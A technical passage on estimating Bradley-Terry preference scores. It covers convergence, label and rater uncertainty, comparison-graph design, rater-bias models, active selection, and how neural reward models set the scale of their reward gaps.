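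Speed matters more when a study refits the model many times, for example to 1,000 resampled datasets. Going by the times Newman reports for the wolf data, 1,000 fits would take about 17 hours with Zermelo's algorithm and 50 minutes with his own.

For any method, comparing each response's actual and expected wins is a better check of convergence than looking at the last change in the estimate. After one pass of Zermelo's algorithm in the example, the expected wins are 5.19, 4.34 and 2.46, while the actual wins are 6, 4 and 2, so the fit isn't finished. The tolerance should be tighter when some pairs are very lopsided, because a large change in their score gap barely changes the expected wins. The check also works only if the win graph is strongly connected. Otherwise, the differences can shrink towards zero while some scores grow without limit.

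The gap of 1.51 in the example has a standard error of about 0.99, and stopping after one pass puts the estimate off by roughly half that. More computation removes this error without new labels, but no solver can reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only twelve labels.

Software defaults can cause an error of similar size even after full convergence. Many logistic-regression programs add an intercept, which this model doesn't have, and some machine-learning libraries add a ridge penalty. A common default is to subtract half the sum of squared scores from the log-likelihood, which reduces the gap between A and C from 1.51 to 1.05. If two programs give different gaps for the same labels, such a penalty is worth checking for before looking for a fault in the solver.

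## Error and bias when labels or raters are few

Once the algorithm has converged, the remaining error in an estimated gap comes from the labels and from the choice of raters. For one pair of responses with $n$ independent labels and a true choice probability $p$, the large-sample standard error of the gap is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

With ten labels at $p = 0.8$, the standard error is 0.79, more than half the reward gap of 1.39. The error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so reducing it to 0.1 takes 625 labels.

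| True choice probability | True gap | Standard error, 10 labels | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 | Approximate bias, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.63 | 400 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 417 | 0.004 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.79 | 625 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.45 | 2,105 | 0.09 |

The last column shows that estimated gaps are also too large on average. If A has won 8 of 10 comparisons, one more win would raise the estimate by 0.81, and one fewer would lower it by only 0.54, so errors in the two directions don't cancel. The bias is approximately

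$$\frac{2p-1}{2n\,p(1-p)}.$$

For ten labels at $p = 0.8$, the formula gives a bias of 0.19, but it is unreliable because 11% of such samples are unanimous and have no finite estimate. The finite estimates average 1.36, slightly below the true gap of 1.386. Adding half a win to each side makes every estimate finite and brings the average over all samples to 1.375, which removes most of the bias.

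With 40 labels, the bias is about 0.05 and the standard error is 0.40, so the bias hardly matters for a single pair. It matters more in an average over many pairs. Over 1,000 such pairs, the standard error of the average gap falls to about 0.01, while the bias stays at about 0.05.

### Errors across a comparison graph

With more than two responses, the precision of a gap depends on every path of comparisons that connects the two responses. The Fisher information matrix is a weighted graph Laplacian, which also describes electrical networks. Each compared pair corresponds to a resistor whose resistance is the variance of that pair's gap estimated from its own labels, $1/(m\,p(1-p))$ for $m$ labels. The large-sample variance of any gap is the effective resistance between the two responses, so variances add along a chain of comparisons and parallel paths reduce the total.

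In the earlier example, where A won 8 of 10 comparisons with B and B won 6 of 10 with C, these variances are 0.625 and 0.417. They sum to 1.04, and the square root of that sum is the standard error of 1.02 for the gap between A and C.

The table compares four ways to spread 160 labels over nine equally good responses.

| Design | Compared pairs | Labels per pair | Smallest standard error of a gap | Largest |
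|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 8 | 20 | 0.45 | 1.26 |
| Ring | 9 | about 18 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Star (one response against all others) | 8 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| All pairs | 36 | about 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With a fixed number of labels, the error between the ends of a chain grows in proportion to the number of links. Joining the ends cuts the chain's largest error by almost half without any extra labels. In a star, the largest error grows only with the square root of the number of links.

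A star is a poor choice when the responses differ widely in score, though. If neighbouring responses are 1 apart, the chain's largest standard error rises to 1.43, while a star centred on the middle response has a standard error of 2.38 for the gap between the best and the worst. The best and the worst each differ from the centre by 4, so nearly every label comparing one of them with the centre favours the higher-scoring response, and there is a 70% chance that all 20 labels on such a pair agree.

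*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* extends the electrical picture to designs with many items. If the range of scores is bounded and the graph is well enough connected, then with probability at least $1 - 1/n^2$ the error in every gap is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{R_{ij}\log n} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}.$$

Here $R_{ij}$ is the effective resistance when every comparison counts equally, and $\lambda_2$ is the graph Laplacian's second-smallest eigenvalue, which is small when the graph has a bottleneck. Adding comparisons never increases the effective resistance between any two items, so there is no need to remove comparisons from an uneven design. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it gives no numerical error for nine responses.

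### Sparse comparisons among many items

Gordon Simons and Yi-Ching Yao first showed in 1999 that, when every pair is compared, all the score errors shrink to zero as the number of items $n$ grows, even if the number of labels per pair stays fixed. This is because each new item brings more comparisons for all the others. Ruijian Han and co-workers extended the result in 2020 to random graphs that include each pair with probability of order $(\log n)^3/n$, which Sun and colleagues summarise as about $n(\log n)^3$ comparisons in total. The later work described earlier lowered the probability to order $\log n/n$.

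These rates describe very large numbers of items. Ignoring constants, $(\log n)^3/n$ is 0.98 for 100 items, which means comparing almost every pair. For 1,000 items it is 0.33, compared with 0.007 for $\log n/n$.

The range of the scores can matter even more than the density. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) gives the condition

$$e^{2M_n}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n p_n}}\;\frac{\log n}{\log (n p_n)} \to 0,$$

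where $p_n$ is the probability of comparing a pair and $M_n$ describes how far apart the scores can be. Raising $M_n$ by 1 multiplies the left side by 7.4, and offsetting that takes roughly 50 times as many comparisons. This is a property of the bound, and actual errors may grow more slowly.

Confidence intervals need stronger results because the errors must also be approximately normal. Fang and colleagues describe one proof for sparse random graphs that requires comparing each selected pair at least $(n\log n)^2$ times, or about 212,000 times for $n = 100$ items. A 2023 result by Gao and colleagues avoids that requirement at nearly the same sparsity.

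Simulations better show what happens at ordinary sizes. Yan, Xu and Yang (2011), in *Grouped Sparse Paired Comparisons in the Bradley-Terry Model*, divided 101 items into a chain of groups and compared each item once with every other item in its own group and the neighbouring groups, so smaller groups meant fewer comparisons. The interval lengths below are for one pair of items near the middle of the list.

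| Number of groups | No finite estimate, all items equal | No finite estimate, best item 10 times as strong as worst | Length of 95% interval for a gap, all items equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 | 0% | 0% | 1.8 |
| About 10 | 0% | 4.7% | 2.7 |
| About 21 | 12.7% | 89.2% | 4.8 |

With 21 groups and equal items, the interval contained the true gap in 94% of the simulations that had a finite estimate. The usual formula therefore worked reasonably well in those cases, but an interval 4.8 wide gives little information about which item is better.

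All these results assume that the labels are independent given the comparison graph. Fang and colleagues add that this implicitly assumes the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the scores. The theory also treats a thousand labels from one person the same as one label from each of a thousand people.

### Few raters with many labels each

Suppose five raters compare answers from two chatbots, A and B, each on 200 different prompts. They choose A on 68%, 74%, 80%, 86% and 92% of their prompts. A wins 800 of the 1,000 comparisons, so its estimated Bradley–Terry score is 1.39 higher than B's. Treating the labels as independent gives a standard error of 0.08 for this difference.

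That figure ignores the differences between the raters. Survey statisticians account for such differences with the design effect. If $R$ raters give $m$ labels each, and two labels from the same rater have correlation $\rho$, then the labels are worth

$$\frac{Rm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The shares in the example imply a correlation of about 0.05, which makes the 1,000 labels worth about 91. The standard error of the gap is then 0.26, more than three times as large.

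| Raters | Labels per rater | Total labels | Equivalent independent labels (ρ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 91 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 290 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 690 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 952 |

If the within-rater correlation is 0.05, five raters' labels can never give more precision than $5/0.05 = 100$ independent labels, however many they provide. Recruiting and training raters also costs money, so collecting one label per rater usually isn't the best plan. If each new rater costs as much as 20 labels, the most precise design for a given budget has about 20 labels per rater ($\sqrt{20 \times 0.95/0.05} \approx 19.5$).

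The correlation depends on the question. Raters may differ consistently in how much they like long answers, which would affect every comparison between a wordy chatbot and a terse one. But their judgements of unrelated factual errors may be almost uncorrelated. A single value of $\rho$ for a whole dataset can therefore be too high for some gaps and too low for others.

The right standard error also depends on whose preferences the gap describes. If it describes only these five people, as it might for five editors choosing a house style, their differences are part of what the study measures and 0.08 is about right. If the five stand in for a larger group of users, another five might have different tastes, and the standard error should be 0.26. Neither figure includes the error from recruiting people who don't resemble the users.

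### Resampling raters

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the observed one and refitting the model to each. Resampling the 1,000 labels individually gives datasets in which all five raters supply about 200 labels each, so the estimates don't capture how results would vary with a different panel of raters. The 95% interval for the share choosing A is about 0.775 to 0.825, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.24 to 1.55.

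Resampling raters means drawing five raters with replacement and keeping all of each one's labels. This captures the differences between raters, but there are only 126 distinct combinations, and the bootstrap standard error is about 11% too small. With so few raters, it is better to treat the five raters' shares as five observations and use a $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for the share is then 0.68 to 0.92, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.76 to 2.4.

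Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026), in *WORLDJEN*, collected 2,696 votes from seven annotators on clips from six video-generation models. Three annotators gave 750 votes each, together 83% of the total, and the other four gave between 50 and 150 each. If tastes vary equally among annotators, an average weighted by these vote counts is only as precise as an equally weighted average over 4.2 people.

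The researchers resampled votes and reported 95% intervals of about ±20 points on a chess-style scale, on which the six models' ratings ran from 1355 to 1614. They concluded that the models form three clearly separate tiers. But if each model's rating varied across people with a standard deviation of 52 points (0.3 in Bradley–Terry scores), the intervals would be about ±54 points, as large as the distance between the top tier and the next. The lowest-rated model would still probably come last, since it was more than 100 points behind.

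Their data suggest that tastes vary. One annotator, a co-author, judged all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice 89.7% of the time, while different annotators agreed 66.9% of the time. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.69 between repeated labels from the same person on the same clips, though the repeated labels came from only one person, who may have remembered some answers. The correlation across different prompts matters more for the ratings, but these figures don't give it directly.

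The votes also share prompts, because each model produced one clip for each of 50 prompts. A clip that turns out well by chance can win several votes. When Inbasekar and colleagues used an AI judge on the same clips and resampled prompts instead of votes, the intervals were between ±55 and ±69 points. Part of the difference is because the AI judge made only 750 comparisons.

### Comparisons from one set of ratings

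Comparisons derived from ratings can be even more closely related. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) asked eight clinicians to rate five possible answers to psychiatric questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Each completed set of ratings produces up to ten pairwise comparisons, excluding ties, so the 657 sets, covering 57 questions, could produce up to 6,570.

These comparisons aren't independent. The numbers in each set put its five answers in a consistent order, so the labels derived from them can't form a cycle. If eight people had each rated all 57 questions once, they would have produced only 456 sets, so at least 201 sets must come from someone who had already rated the same question. An analysis that treats all the comparisons as independent would greatly overstate the precision of the scores.

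Lamparth and colleagues fitted an offset and a slope for each clinician, with penalties to keep the offset close to 0 and the slope close to 1. As a rough check, they looked at how the model ranked the answer that each question's writer considered best. It always ranked that answer in the top three, while the ordinary Bradley–Terry model sometimes ranked it last. They state that their probabilities don't reflect uncertainty in the estimated parameters. The clinicians gave about 82 sets of ratings each, which is a fair amount of data for estimating their offsets and slopes, but the scores for each question rest on an average of 11.5 sets.

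### Many raters with few labels each

Recruiting many raters creates a different problem if the model also estimates something separately for each of them. Suppose rater $k$ has a position bias $b_k$, so that the log-odds of choosing the response on the left are

$$b_k + s_{\text{left}} - s_{\text{right}}.$$

Suppose 1,000 raters each compare A with B twice, once with A on the left and once with A on the right. A's true score is 1.39 higher than B's, and no rater has a position bias. On average, 640 raters choose A both times, 40 choose B both times and 320 choose each response once. A wins 80% of the comparisons, so the ordinary Bradley–Terry estimate of the gap is correct.

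A model with a free bias for each rater instead estimates the gap at 2.77, exactly twice the true one. The 320 raters who chose each response once picked the same side both times, so the model fits their labels perfectly by making their biases infinite, and those labels then contribute nothing to the estimated gap. The estimate therefore depends only on the other 680 raters, among whom A wins 94% of the comparisons. Recruiting 10,000 raters would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce this error.

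The doubling holds for any two comparisons per rater. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the score gaps, left minus right, in a rater's two comparisons, and suppose the rater chose left the first time and right the second. The log-likelihood of these labels is highest at $b_k = -(g_1+g_2)/2$, where it equals

$$2\log\sigma\left(\frac{g_1-g_2}{2}\right).$$

Conditional likelihood avoids estimating the bias. Given that a rater chose left exactly once, the probability that it happened in the first comparison is

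$$\frac{e^{b_k+g_1}}{e^{b_k+g_1}+e^{b_k+g_2}} = \sigma(g_1-g_2),$$

because $b_k$ cancels. Joint estimation therefore maximises the same expression with every gap halved, so its estimated gaps are exactly double the conditional ones.

In 1948, Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described this kind of failure, now known as the incidental-parameter problem. Each new rater adds two labels and one unknown, so the information per unknown never grows. Collecting more labels from each rater helps, but only gradually. With four labels per rater, two in each position, the estimated gap in the example is still about 2.04.

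The conditional estimate is less precise because it discards the raters who always chose the same side. In the example, its standard error is 0.08, compared with 0.06 for the ordinary model. But if biases vary, the ordinary model underestimates the gap between scores. For example, if half the raters have a bias of 1 towards the left and half have a bias of 1 towards the right, showing each response equally often on both sides keeps the order correct, but the pooled labels give a gap of 1.13 instead of 1.39. Another option is to assume that the biases come from a common distribution and estimate its spread, which adds one unknown instead of a thousand.

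Conditioning doesn't remove a rater's sensitivity in the same way, because sensitivity multiplies the gap instead of adding to it. Models of rater reliability therefore still need a prior or the partial pooling described earlier.

### A Bayesian model of rater quality

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, propose such a model, called BBQ, which first appeared in October 2025. Rater $r$ follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability $q_r$ and otherwise flips a coin:

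$$P_r(i \text{ beats } j) = q_r\,\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j} + \frac{1-q_r}{2}.$$

Choosing by coin flip with probability $1-q_r$ has the same effect as reversing a choice with probability $(1-q_r)/2$, so BBQ has the same choice probabilities as CrowdBT restricted to raters who reverse at most half of their choices on average. BBQ adds priors on the strengths and on $q_r$. Its algorithm first estimates the chance that each label was a real judgement, then updates the strengths and rater qualities, weighting each label by that chance.

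In a study of image-compression methods, Aczel and colleagues tested the model by resampling raters, so their results show how much a ranking depends on the panel. They counted how often each fitting method produced the same winner as a public leaderboard.

| Raters | Bayesian Bradley–Terry without rater quality | CrowdBT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |

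The overall rankings differed much less. On the unscreened data, the correlation with the leaderboard's order was 0.843 for BBQ and 0.837 for the model without rater quality. The difference in picking the winner is still large, but two of the researchers worked for a company that sells rankings and rater-quality evaluations of this kind, so an independent test would be useful.

BBQ needs several raters and several comparisons from each to tell good raters from bad ones. With few of either, it performed about the same as the Bayesian model without rater quality. CrowdBT failed to converge with only one or two raters. BBQ also cannot represent a careful rater with unusual tastes. It would assign that person a low rater quality $q_r$, which makes the ranking steadier by giving a minority less influence.

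### Dropping a few votes

A statistically significant order can depend on a small share of the votes. Suppose A and B are almost equally popular and A leads by $z$ standard errors after $n$ votes. A then has about $z\sqrt{n}$ more wins than B, so removing that many of A's wins produces a tie. This is a fraction $z/\sqrt{n}$ of all votes.

| Votes | A's lead over B at two standard errors | Share of votes to remove for a tie |
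|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% |

Losing 2% of the votes at random would almost never change the order when A leads by two standard errors. The calculation instead removes the votes that most support A's lead, so it matters when someone could have manipulated the votes or when a data-cleaning rule removes one side's votes more often. A few thousand well-chosen votes can therefore easily change the order on a large public leaderboard, even when its standard errors are very small.

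Removing one rater at a time makes more sense in a small panel. In the example with five raters, leaving out the one who chose A most often lowers the gap from 1.39 to 1.21, and leaving out the one who chose A least often raises it to 1.59. All five preferred A, so removing any one of them can change the size of the gap but not the order.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Active selection uses the labels collected so far to decide which pair to show next. A label provides little information when one item is very likely to win, so a simple rule is to pick pairs whose outcome is hard to predict.

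Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, used simulations to test several rules for choosing which pair to compare next. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome recovered the ranking best when noise was low or moderate. At the highest noise levels, it was better to choose the pair expected to most increase the separation between the items' scores relative to their uncertainty. With moderate noise, replacing 30% of the outcomes with random choices had little effect on the rankings. Random choices don't favour any item, so this result is encouraging about careless raters but less so about raters whose unusual tastes favour particular items.

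The same paper cites advice from educational assessment that about ten comparisons per item are usually enough for a reliable ranking. With ten evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is about 0.63. About 80% of the variation in the estimated scores then comes from differences in the true scores if the true scores have a standard deviation of 1.26, but only half does if their standard deviation is 0.63. Ten comparisons may therefore be enough for essays by a whole year group but not for similar answers from one language model.

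Active selection can also make scores look more reliable than they are, a problem Tom Bramley has warned about in exam marking. Suppose a program keeps showing two equally good responses until one leads by three wins. This takes nine labels on average and always ends with a nonzero estimated gap, such as 0.69 after a 6–3 result. Similarly, a program that moves on when a pair looks settled leaves lucky early leads uncorrected and collects more labels on pairs that look close, so the estimated scores spread out too much.

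When a program uses earlier labels to choose the next pairs, the likelihood of the labels is the same as if the pairs had been fixed in advance, so the fitting method doesn't need to change. But the usual standard errors and bootstrap intervals become unreliable, because different labels would have led to different pairs. Aczel and colleagues advise caution about their own bootstrap results for two datasets that used active selection. Jayasinghe and colleagues keep choosing some pairs at random, which their proof of convergence requires. A small study could do the same and refit the model to the random pairs alone. That estimate would be less precise, but its standard errors wouldn't depend on how the program chose the other pairs.

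## Scores computed by a neural reward model

Typically, each response appears in only one comparison with one label, so scores fitted separately for each response have no finite estimates. A network can still give useful scores because it uses the same weights to score every response. But if the network is flexible enough to fit every label, the size of the gaps between its scores depends heavily on how developers train it.

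### Identification through features

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r_\theta(x,y) = \theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$. For a language model, $\phi$ would usually be the final internal state of the pretrained network, and $\theta$ would be the weights of the linear layer on top. The log-odds that $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$ are then $\theta\cdot z$, where $z = \phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$ is the difference between the two responses' features.

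Exact choice probabilities determine $\theta$ if the feature differences of the labelled pairs span all $d$ dimensions. Equivalently, the matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top$$

must be invertible, which takes at least $d$ pairs. If it isn't, some change to the weights leaves every labelled gap as it was. Suppose that in every labelled pair, the response with an extra hundred words also has one extra citation. Weights of 0.3 for length and 0.1 for citations then fit exactly as well as 0.1 and 0.3. The labels determine only the sum of the two weights, so they can't predict how raters would judge two answers of equal length with different numbers of citations.

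The gap between two responses' scores can be identified even if the weights are not. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both, so its weight could be anything, but the gap depends only on the second feature's weight.

The condition on the comparison graph is a special case. If each response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others, then each weight is the score of one response and can vary freely, and $\Sigma$ is the graph's Laplacian matrix. On a connected graph, adding the same constant to every score is the only change that preserves all the gaps between scores.

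### The error bound for a linear reward

When $\Sigma$ is invertible, the main estimation result of Zhu and colleagues implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\hat\theta\cdot z_i-\theta^*\cdot z_i\big)^2}\;\le\;\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB}}.$$

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the gaps of the labelled pairs. The length of a feature vector is at most $L$, the length of $\theta$ is at most $B$, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. $\gamma$ equals $p(1-p)$ for a pair with a gap of $LB$, so the bound grows quickly as larger gaps become possible. Raising $LB$ from 1 to 5 makes the bound 30 times as large, and offsetting that would take almost 900 times as many labels.

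For a new pair with feature difference $z$, the error is at most the same bound multiplied by $\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}$. Suppose labelled pairs vary a lot in length, with a mean squared difference of 1, but little in factual errors, with a mean squared difference of 0.01, and the two differences are uncorrelated. The multiplier is then 1 for a new pair that differs only by one unit of length and 10 for a pair that differs only by one unit of factual errors. Zhu and colleagues suggest labelling the pair with the largest multiplier next, which would favour pairs that differ in factual errors.

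The bound is less informative for features from a real language model. With 4,096 features and 10,000 labels, the square root is 0.64. Since $\gamma$ is at most 1/4, dividing by it makes the bound at least 2.56 times the unknown constant. The theorem also assumes that the layers producing the features are fixed, but developers usually train them.

The limit $B$ also keeps the estimate finite, because Zhu and colleagues search only among weight vectors of length at most $B$. But under separation, when some weights rank every labelled pair correctly, the estimate has length exactly $B$, so the choice of $B$ sets its scale.

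### Convergence for deep networks

Sun and colleagues prove a convergence result for networks that compute rewards from a fixed embedding with $d$ coordinates. It measures how far the network's predicted choice probabilities are from the true ones by a form of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between them. They cap the logarithm because a confident wrong prediction would otherwise make the average infinite. Apart from constants, the network's depth and logarithms of $n$, the error falls in proportion to

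$$n^{-\frac{(1+a)k}{(1+a)k+d}}.$$

Here $k$ describes how smooth the true reward is, and $a$ describes how rarely the data contain lopsided pairs. The theorem needs several conditions:

- The true reward must be a smooth function of the embedding.
- Pairs with choice probabilities near 0 or 1 must be rare.
- Every weight must lie between −1 and 1, and the number of nonzero weights must be limited.
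- Training must come close to the lowest loss that any such network can reach.

The rate depends strongly on $d$. With $k=2$ and $a=1$, halving the term above takes about 11 times as many labels if the embedding has 10 coordinates, and $2^{501}$ times as many if it has 2,000, a common size for small language models. Networks may learn much faster than this when only a few directions in the embedding matter to raters, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

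Accurate probabilities give accurate reward gaps only when the two responses have fairly similar rewards. Moving from a probability of 0.50 to 0.51 changes the gap by 0.04, but moving from 0.98 to 0.99 changes it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses with similar rewards. The guarantee also covers only the kind of pair in the data. If raters compare only responses to the same prompt, the network can converge to the right gaps within each prompt, but each prompt's free constant remains undetermined.

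The limits on the weights matter most for the scale, because they stop the theorem's network from memorising individual labels. A reward model built on a language model with billions of weights has no such limits.

### Why the gaps keep growing

For a pair with a single label, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the preferred response's reward minus the other's. Its slope is $-\sigma(-\Delta)$, which is never zero, so each training step widens the gap a little more. If the network can move this gap without affecting others, and the steps are small, then

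$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta+e^{\Delta}=t+1$$

when the gap starts at zero. Training time $t$ is the number of steps times the effective step size. For large $t$, the gap is close to $\log t$, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3.

Developers can stop this growth with weight decay, which penalises large weights. The simplest version adds $\tfrac{c}{2}\Delta^2$ to the loss, so the gap settles where $c\Delta=\sigma(-\Delta)$. Label smoothing instead replaces the label 1 with $1-\epsilon$, so the gap settles at $\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$.

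| What limits the gap | Setting | Fitted gap after one label | Implied choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | t = 10 | 2.18 | 0.90 |
| Training time | t = 100 | 4.57 | 0.99 |
| Training time | t = 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.999 |
| Weight decay | c = 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| Weight decay | c = 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.97 |
| Label smoothing | ε = 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Label smoothing | ε = 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.99 |

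The label is the same in every row, so the gaps differ only because of the training settings. If the network treats each pair separately, a pair on which raters would split 60–40 gets the same gap as one on which they would split 95–5.

When a network relies on features shared across pairs, conflicting labels on pairs it can't distinguish can determine the scale of its scores. If it can't distinguish 100 similar pairs, and raters chose the more detailed response in 80 of them, the best-fitting gap between the more detailed response's score and the other's is 1.39, however long training lasts. As a flexible network learns to tell those pairs apart, it can fit the 20 exceptions individually, and the gaps start growing again.

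A reward model needs little flexibility to fit every label perfectly. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a linear rule can usually fit random labels perfectly when there are fewer than about two examples per feature. With 4,096 features, the limit is about 8,000 pairs. Real labels are easier to fit than random ones because they follow patterns.

Weight decay and smoothing also affect gaps that the data alone would determine. With 80 of 100 labels on one side, smoothing by 0.1 lowers the effective share from 0.80 to 0.74 and the gap from 1.39 to 1.05.

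### Pairs that look alike to the network

The gaps don't all grow at the same speed. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, break the gradient for each pair into two factors. Write $h_w$ and $h_l$ for the network's final internal states for the preferred and rejected responses. The gradient on the last linear layer then has length

$$\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert.$$

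The first factor is the prediction error, and the second is the distance between the two internal states. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper bound of the same form, under a smoothness assumption.

If the network's error is the same on two pairs, but the internal states for one pair's responses are ten times as far apart, that pair's update to the last layer is ten times as large. The update changes the pair's own gap 100 times as much, because the gap is the last layer's weights multiplied by the same difference in internal states. In the table above, one pair could be at $t=10$ with a gap of 2.18 while the other is at $t=1{,}000$ with a gap of 6.90. After limited training, a large gap may therefore reflect only a large difference between the two responses' internal states.

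Xie and colleagues found this pattern on RewardBench. Its reasoning pairs, which often contrast a correct solution with a nearly identical wrong one, had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Safety pairs, where one response refuses and the other complies, were much further apart. Their method, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between its internal states, measured relative to a running average. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

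| Base model and training data | Bradley–Terry, average | NormBT, average | Bradley–Terry, reasoning | NormBT, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.3% | 73.6% | 75.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.2% | 77.0% | 71.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork data | 78.6% | 80.1% | 77.5% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork data | 80.3% | 81.5% | 67.1% | 74.6% |

Most of the gain is in reasoning, as expected from the gradient analysis, and accuracy on some other categories fell slightly. NormBT gives a pair the same weight whichever response the rater chose, so it doesn't change the log-odds that a correct model would converge to with unlimited labels. The scaled loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference* differs in this respect because it weights labels by how strong the stated preference is. The gaps still grow under NormBT, but at more similar rates.

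Xie and colleagues also tested label smoothing, which lowered average accuracy from 72.3% to 70.0% with Gemma and from 75.2% to 74.4% with Llama on Unified-Feedback. Hong and co-workers' 2025 penalty, which keeps rewards close to zero, left the Gemma average almost unchanged at 72.2%. So a setting that affects the scale may or may not lower accuracy, and a developer who tunes only for accuracy has little reason to choose one scale over another.

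### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

No set of scores may match raters' choice probabilities, either because the preferences are inconsistent or because the network's features leave something out. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show what unlimited labels lead to in that case. Apart from a constant, the expected loss per label is

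$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} f_{ij}\left[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}+(1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-q_{ij}}\right],$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that involve the pair, $p_{ij}$ is the true choice probability and $q_{ij}$ is the model's. The bracket is the KL divergence between the two. The fit therefore recovers the closest probabilities that the model can represent, and what counts as closest depends on how often raters compared each pair.

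For example, suppose a reward model's only feature is length, and each pair differs by 100 words. Raters prefer the longer answer 80% of the time for coding questions and 40% of the time for customer emails. If the dataset contains equal numbers of each, the model predicts 60% for both, a score gap of 0.41. If 90% of the pairs are coding questions, it predicts 76% for both, a score gap of 1.15. Adding coding labels widens the score gap in favour of longer emails, although raters' preferences about emails haven't changed.

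In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues trained the same kind of network on two datasets, one that followed a Bradley–Terry model and one altered so that no scores could match it. Both datasets had the same best-fitting scores, and with 131,072 labels, the network's scores were close to them in both cases. The average error in the choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the first dataset but 6.6 for the second, and more labels can't remove the part of that error caused by using the wrong model.

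A good fit doesn't prove that the scores measure quality. Xing points out that if raters favor familiar formats or concise answers, and each response has a fixed amount of this appeal, Bradley–Terry scores can represent the bias perfectly. Each score is then the quality raters noticed plus this appeal. The log-odds still sum to zero around every loop, so the cycle test doesn't detect the bias.

Scores can also reflect how developers assembled the data. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the preferred and rejected responses for each prompt come independently from two distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$, a Bradley–Terry model always fits, with score $\log(p_+/p_-)$. Some datasets use a strong language model for the preferred responses and a weak one for the rejected ones. Suppose a stock phrase appears in 30% of the strong model's responses and 10% of the weak model's, independently of the prompt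 and the rest of the response. Including the phrase then raises the score by $\log\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.1\times0.7}=1.35$, whether or not people like it. If developers instead make the preferred response by editing the rejected one, the two aren't independent, and the Bradley–Terry model may not fit.

### Connectivity without a graph

Pukdee and colleagues also extend the idea of a connected comparison graph to networks. For any two reward functions that the network could represent, they compare how much the functions differ on the score gaps in the training pairs with how much they differ on responses in the intended use. Connectivity is the smallest ratio of the first difference to the second, over all choices of the two functions. If it is near zero, two networks can fit the training labels equally well and still give very different scores in use. For a table of scores, connectivity reduces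 to the eigenvalue that measures a graph's bottlenecks, and for a linear reward, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix like $\Sigma$.

One study trained linear reward layers on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts. It used another reward model's ranking of the responses as the correct order.

| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
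|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

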